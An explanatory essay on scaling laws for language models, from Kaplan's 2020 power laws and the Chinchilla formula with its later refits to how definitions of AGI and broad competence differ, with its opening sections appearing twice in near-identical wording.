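# How far scaling trends predict the emergence of broadly capable, multi-domain AI systems

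## What are scaling trends, and how could they lead to broad competence?

A scaling trend is a regular relationship between the resources used to build an AI system and how well it performs. The best-studied trends concern language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict more text, which lets them produce it. From 2020 onward, researchers found that their prediction error falls along smooth curves as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. They described these curves with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to one or more of these quantities.

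Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs. Many people also infer from them that if performance improves predictably with computing power, and computing power keeps growing, then building systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work might take only more money and time. The evidence is much better for some steps in that inference than for others.

### How developers train and test a language model

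A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training begins with pretraining. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next passage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge, in some sense, but all it does is continue text.

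Post-training turns that raw model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards the model's good answers and penalises its bad ones, making the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer, which is inexpensive and leaves little room for dispute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements came mostly from bigger pretraining runs until about the start of 2025, and have since come increasingly from post-training and inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering, for instance to reason at length). The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining.

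Researchers measure pretraining by the model's loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, so lower is better.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

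People who want a model to do something care little about its loss. They look instead at its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Guessing earns 25%, and human experts average about 90%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top. Researchers can then no longer use it to tell those models apart, so they have to build a harder one.

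An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps to reach a goal. Software around the model gives it a web browser, a memory or a command line, and feeds the result of each action back to it. Instead of giving one answer, as on an exam question, an agent may have to work out the steps of a job that would take a person hours, so researchers have begun to measure agents by the length of the jobs they can finish.

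### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters reduced loss by about 5%, and using ten times as much compute efficiently reduced it by about 11%. The network's shape had only a slight effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied fortyfold.

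The power law relating loss to compute is remarkably regular and held over more than six orders of magnitude. But returns diminish, because each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends could not continue indefinitely, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Their equations also became inconsistent with each other at a training compute of roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Beyond that point, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the loss they predicted from the amount of data such a run would use. They thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and concluded that the laws must break down at or before it. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times that much compute, so forecasts cannot rely on the 2020 equations unchanged.

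"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave practical advice, part of which was wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times more text. Following this advice, developers trained very large models on modest amounts of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

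### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went over the ground again with more than 400 models, the largest of over 16 billion parameters. They modelled the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size. A sets the size of this extra loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, with B and β in the same roles. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to their training runs rather than deriving them from theory, and published E =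 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34. That power is about 4,870, so the term is 0.083. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

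That step multiplies the training compute by a hundred and halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token (a geometric average) rises from about 14% to about 16%. The formula does not show whether this improvement is large or trivial.

The formula also shows what had gone wrong with Gopher. For 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens the size penalty is only 0.05, while the data penalty is 0.25. Almost everything that more training could still gain lay in more text. The analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues called for model size and data to grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by spending Gopher's compute budget differently, on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. They named it Chinchilla, and its dimensions are those of the worked example.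 It scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. (The two models differed in a few smaller ways as well, such as the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the new allocation may not deserve all of the credit.)

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, which developers normally lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group had used a single schedule for all its models, so runs measured partway through had not yet benefited from the lowered rate. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Later work added other causes, including whether each group counted certain parameters and how carefully it tuned the smallest models.

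The formula's constants then needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not obtain the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original values fitted the points badly because the original paper had rounded them too coarsely and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The replicators estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

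| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same predictions for existing models but diverge at larger scales. The revised floor E is 0.13 higher than the old one, which is as much as the entire improvement the old constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. The first fit predicts a loss of 1.81 for the bigger model, slightly below the lowest loss possible for any model under the second fit. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so this comparison is not exact. A fit can match its data very well and still leave uncertain where the curve levels off.

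Chinchilla's practical advice on how much data to use per parameter has held up better than the fitted constants in its scaling law. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each reading and found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter every time. The revised constants imply the same ratio, which is also the one used to train Chinchilla.

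Developers now deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A small model is cheap to run, so a company that expects to answer a great many questions will pay more for training to save on every answer. The formula predicts that a model with LLaMA-3's parameter and token counts would perform slightly worse than Chinchilla at about a ninth of the size. Its predicted loss, where lower is better, is 1.95 against Chinchilla's 1.94 with the old constants, and 2.02 against 1.97 with the new ones. These figures are illustrative, not measured, because LLaMA-3 was trained on different text.

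### What the formula holds for

A scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of data. Changing the text or how it is split into tokens also changes the law's constants, so a loss of 1.9 on one collection of text is not equivalent to a loss of 1.9 on another. Some features do carry over. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web collection and on computer code, the rule of increasing model size and data together held for both. However, all their runs used less than one full pass over the data, so they had no evidence on what happens when text runs short and a model has to train on it repeatedly.

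A scaling law for one way of training also depends on that training being done well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to small models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With four combinations, no law was visible, and with 16, the points were still too noisy to fit. A curve emerged at 64, but it didn't predict the larger models accurately until 256. The smooth curve therefore describes the best results a method allows, and a careless laboratory will do worse than it predicts. Larger models were far less sensitive to their settings, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasters.

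A bigger omission is that no term in L(N, D) refers to a task. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether a lower loss brings better performance on language tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies produced it. For example, by the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 below Gopher's, but its average on MMLU was 7.6 points higher. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

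Loss averaged over all tokens can hide differences in how a model performs on individual tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which average loss falls smoothly while some tasks improve, others level off and a few get worse. Two models with the same average loss can make quite different errors, and one may be weak on exactly the tokens that a particular task depends on.

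Much of this seems to depend on the training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes and designs and found that the choice of pretraining data determined how loss on one body of text related to loss on others and on test tasks. Size, tokenization and even large differences in architecture had little effect. Lourie and colleagues rely on this result when they treat models with equal loss as equally capable, an assumption they make only for models with the same pretraining data. Rival companies do not share their data, so even an outsider who learned the loss of two competing models would not know which was more capable.

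### From compute to broad competence

I call an AI system broadly capable if it performs competently across most kinds of cognitive work, including unfamiliar kinds, without anyone rebuilding it for each one.

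## What are scaling trends, and how could they lead to broad competence?

A scaling trend is a regular relationship between the resources that go into an AI system and how well it performs. The best-studied trends concern language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict, and so produce, more text. Around 2020, researchers found that these models' prediction error falls along smooth curves as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. They described these curves with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to one or more of these quantities.

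Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs. Many people also take them to mean that if performance climbs predictably with computing power, and computing power keeps growing, then systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work might be only a matter of money and time. The evidence is much better for some steps in that inference than for others.

### How developers train and test a language model

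A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training begins with pretraining. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next passage. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey whose writers included more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model has picked up a great deal of information, but it only continues text.

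Post-training turns that raw model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, making the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements came mostly from bigger pretraining runs until about the start of 2025, but since then they have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering, for instance to reason at length).

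Researchers measure pretraining by its loss. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for a probability of one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. A model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, and lower is better.

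Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

People who want to use a model care less about its loss than about how well it performs tasks. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Guessing earns 25%, and human experts average about 90%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so its scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers then have to build a harder one.

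An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Software around the model gives it a web browser, a memory or a command line, and feeds the result of each action back to it. Agents may have to complete jobs that would take a person hours, rather than give a single answer to an exam question, so researchers now measure them by the length of the jobs they can finish.

### The laws of 2020

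Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times as much compute, allocated efficiently, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape had little effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied fortyfold.

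The trend is remarkably regular, holding across eight orders of magnitude in compute. But a power law also implies diminishing returns, and each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends could not continue forever, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Their equations also contradicted each other beyond a training compute of roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where the loss predicted from compute fell below the loss predicted from the amount of data such a run would use. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point, though they thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times as much compute, so forecasts cannot rely on the original 2020 equations.

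Part of their practical advice was wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times more compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on modest amounts of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

### The Chinchilla formula

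Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went over the ground again with more than 400 models, the largest of over 16 billion parameters. They modelled the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size. A sets how large this added loss is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, with B and β in the same roles. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to their training runs rather than deriving them from theory, and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34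 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34 (about 4,870), which is 0.083. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.163. Adding the constant 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

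That step multiplies training compute by a hundred and halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The probability that the model typically gives to the right next token (a geometric average) therefore rises from about 14% to about 16%. The formula does not show whether this improvement is large or trivial.

It does show what had gone wrong with Gopher. For 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens the size penalty is only 0.05, while the data penalty is 0.25. Most of what further training could gain lay in more text. The analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues called for model size and data to grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by spending Gopher's compute budget differently, on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. They named it Chinchilla, and its dimensions are those of the worked example. It scored 67.6% on MMLU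 against Gopher's 60.0%. (The two models differed in a few smaller ways as well, such as the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the new allocation may not deserve all of the credit.)

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, which developers normally lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its models. Models measured partway through a run had not yet benefited from the lower rate, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Later work added other causes, including which parameters each group counted and how carefully it tuned its smallest models.

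The formula's constants then needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original values fitted the points badly because the original paper had rounded them too coarsely and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed. The replicators also estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs.

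| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same losses for the models that DeepMind built but diverge at larger scales, so a close fit to the data does not settle where the curve levels off. The revised floor E is 0.13 higher than the old one, a difference about as large as the total reduction in loss that the old constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. The first fit predicts a loss of 1.81 for the bigger model, which is slightly below the lowest loss possible for any model under the second fit. The standard error on the new floor is 0.03, so this comparison is not exact.

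The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up better than its constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the 2022 paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. When they refitted the scaling law under each interpretation, the best ratio was always about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio used to train Chinchilla.

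Developers now deliberately exceed the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Small models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects to answer a huge number of questions will spend more on training to save on each answer. By the formula, a model with this many parameters and tokens should have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla (1.95 against 1.94 with the old constants, 2.02 against 1.97 with the new) at about a ninth of the size. LLaMA-3's actual training text was different, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it.

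### What the formula holds for

A scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of data. Its constants change with the text and with how the text is split into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 on one collection of text is not directly comparable to a loss of 1.9 on another. Some features do carry over. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web collection and on computer code, they again found that model size and data should grow together. However, all the runs in their analysis used less than one full pass over the data, so they had no evidence on what happens when text runs short and a model has to train on it repeatedly.

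The law also assumes that the models were trained well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to small models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of training settings were tried at each size. No law was visible with four combinations, and the points were still too noisy to fit with 16. A curve emerged with 64, but it didn't predict the larger models accurately until 256. The curve therefore describes the best results a method allows, and poorly tuned models will do worse than it predicts. The same experiments found that larger models were much less sensitive to their settings, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasters.

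A bigger omission is that L(N, D) doesn't include performance on any task. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that it would be important to investigate whether a lower loss brings better performance on language tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't reveal the particular technologies underneath. For example, the formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.06 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla's average score on MMLU was 7.6 points higher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

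*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the average loss falls smoothly while some tasks improve, others level off and some get worse. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, two models can have the same loss but distribute their errors differently, and one may be weak on the tokens that a particular task depends on.

Training data seems to decide much of how a model's loss relates to its abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one body of text related to its loss on others and on test tasks. Size, tokenization and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. Lourie and colleagues rely on this result when they treat models with equal loss as equally able, provided the models share the same pretraining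 data. Rival companies train on different data, so an outsider who learned the losses of two competing models would still not know which was more capable.

### From compute to broad competence

A broadly capable system is one that performs competently across most kinds of cognitive work, including unfamiliar work, without anyone rebuilding it for each. The argument that scaling leads there has four links:

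1. Compute to loss: more training compute, well spent, produces a model with a lower loss.
2. Loss to task scores: a model with a lower loss scores higher on tests of particular tasks.
3. Task scores to long tasks: models that score higher on such tests can, as agents, carry out longer pieces of work.
4. Long tasks to many fields: agents that carry out long pieces of work where researchers have measured them can do the same in most other fields.

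Each of these is an empirical claim, and none follows from the one above it. Someone could consistently accept the whole Chinchilla analysis and reject every claim after it.

Predicting loss from compute has by far the best support, although how low loss can go is uncertain. Work on models with equal losses shows that the relationship between loss and task scores depends on the data. Loss would also fail to predict emergent abilities, which appear abruptly as models grow and are not visible in smaller ones.

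Mistakes accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of the time. The two agents would look nearly identical on a test of single steps. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this example is greatly simplified, but it shows why a benchmark score may be a poor guide to the length of task an agent can complete, and why a small gain in the score might accompany a very large gain in task length.

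The hardest claim to test is that scaling leads to competence across many fields. Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from software engineering, where a program can check the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning extend beyond mathematics and programming.

Forecasters often skip intermediate steps and plot test scores directly against compute, or task length directly against the date. They then don't have to estimate the loss, which companies rarely publish. But the points on such a plot come from many laboratories with different data and methods, so the plot lacks the experimental control that made the original scaling laws convincing.

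### Trends against compute and trends against the calendar

Scaling trends can relate performance to the compute used in a training run or to the date. Trends over time combine the effects of everything that changed in the meantime, including larger budgets, better chips, better algorithms, more data, and new kinds of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several trends over time. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a further factor of two to six a year. The length of the software tasks that agents complete doubled about every seven months over the six years studied, and the pace has quickened since.

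Predicting a date from a scaling law requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute halved the removable part of the loss. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes a little under three years, or between 16 months and two years if better algorithms are counted as extra compute. If compute only doubled each year, it would take more than six and a half years. A calendar trend can therefore change sharply, because investors lose patience or somebody finds a better method, while the scaling law stays the same.

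Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected benchmark results for several thousand models, most of which anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The boundary barely moved on four of the six benchmarks. On a set of hard mathematics problems it kept rising, so the best later models scored higher than the best earlier ones with the same pretraining compute.

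Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training suggests why the boundary rose in mathematics but stayed stable on four other benchmarks. On a test that relies on knowledge, raw pretrained models already came close to the boundary, so post-training added little. In mathematics they fell far short of it, which left much more room for better post-training to raise scores over time. The comparisons covered only the range of compute common to both periods, so the stable results are not evidence about much larger runs. Within that range, a forecast from compute alone would have been fairly accurate for the four stable benchmarks and too low for mathematics.

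## What would an AI system have to do to count as broadly capable?

Unlike a forecast about a mathematics benchmark, a forecast about broad competence can't be checked until somebody settles what "competently" and "most kinds of cognitive work" mean. Researchers usually argue about this under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their definitions differ enough that the same system could satisfy one and clearly fail another.

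The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The second milestone seems to follow almost directly from the first, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, people who expect powerful AI within a few years can also easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

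### Doing the work that people do

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers could see whether a system met this definition, and one that needed an expert beside it at every step would not qualify. But "most" could mean most tasks, working hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. Physical work is economically valuable too, though OpenAI probably did not have it in mind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, noted that the company shut down its robotics division in 2021.

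Automation also changes which work is valuable, because the price of a job falls once machines do it for almost nothing, and the work that still pays well is increasingly work that machines do badly. AI might therefore take over most of the work people were paid for in 2018 without ever outperforming them at most of the work they are paid for now. A usable test has to base its list of jobs on a specific date.

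The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term AGI and defines several narrower milestones. One is "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass the test for TED-AI, a system that arrived today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It would have to manage any tenth of those jobs at once on half of the country's AI computing power, which limits, at least roughly, how much computing power it can use per job. The test doesn't quite match the definition, because the 5% of jobs that the system may leave to people could be those of the top experts.

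### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems as narrow or general and rate their performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means people who are literate and fluent in it. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so ChatGPT was only an Emerging AGI in September 2023, although it wrote short essays at the Competent level.

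The grid makes it easier to see where some definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI best matched many existing definitions, but that the one in OpenAI's charter was closer to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every forecast of what AI will be able to do and still differ by years on when AGI will arrive.

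Breadth is the less developed side. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set the share that a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme gave generality only two values, and proposed five grades based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Grades suit a study of trends much better than a yes-or-no measure because they can record intermediate progress.

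Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They require the ability to learn new skills and to recognise when to ask a person for help, but not physical skills.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists derived that theory from more than a century of statistical work on which test results correlate, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI.

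| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, which the tests measure with requests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Both models also scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that covers hallucinations, or confident false statements.

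Scores in three of the ten domains did not change between the two models, and if those three stayed where they were, the total could not pass 77. A forecaster who relied only on the totals would be misled, since a straight line through 27 and 57 reaches 100 before the end of the decade.

These ratings date from October 2025 and cover no newer model, so 57% does not measure what AI can do now. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the same work.

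Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level cognition, not the know-how of particular professions, and that their total score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100% without being able to prepare a company's tax return. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition treats breadth as coverage of the ten domains and does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

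*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tests to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The system would get a percentile in each of ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, but no overall score. Lagging behind people in any one faculty would show that the system lacked human generality. The proposal is not yet fully usable because several faculties lack good tests. Nor has anyone established how much a weakness in one faculty harms real work. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so a memory test provides information about much besides memory. Researchers have to check separately whether the abilities of AI systems are related in the same way.

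### Learning something new

All of these tests reward skill at chosen tasks. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system good at nearly any such task without making it better at tasks nobody chose. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, takes this objection from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilled at it, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can match the learning efficiency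 of humans.

A system could meet a work-based definition without meeting ARC Prize's, and vice versa. A model trained on every existing remote job might pass the AI Futures Project's test even if it couldn't handle a new kind of job. ARC Prize's definition would be satisfied by a system that learned as fast as a person but knew nothing yet, although that system couldn't do any job until it had learned how.

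Pretraining on more text is a very effective way to increase a model's skill, so test scores that rise with training compute are not, on their own, evidence that models are learning more efficiently. Models may also be learning more efficiently, but researchers have to measure that separately.

### Many specialised systems in place of one

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler doubted that broad capability had to belong to a single system. He described "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS), a growing collection of AI systems that each provide some service, such as translating documents or designing circuit boards. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, whereas a general agent pursues open-ended goals for as long as it takes. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, Drexler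 said that "comprehensive" in CAIS has the same role as "general" in AGI, since the collection covers every task even though no single service does. AI can increasingly automate research and development, so the collection can grow to cover new tasks. Some of the resulting systems may be agents, but CAIS does not depend on them.

No single service of this kind is broadly capable. Whether the whole collection is depends on who builds new services for unfamiliar tasks. If human engineers have to build each one, the collection is a very productive software industry rather than a broadly capable system. If the collection can quickly build them itself, a customer would have little reason to care that it contains no general agent.

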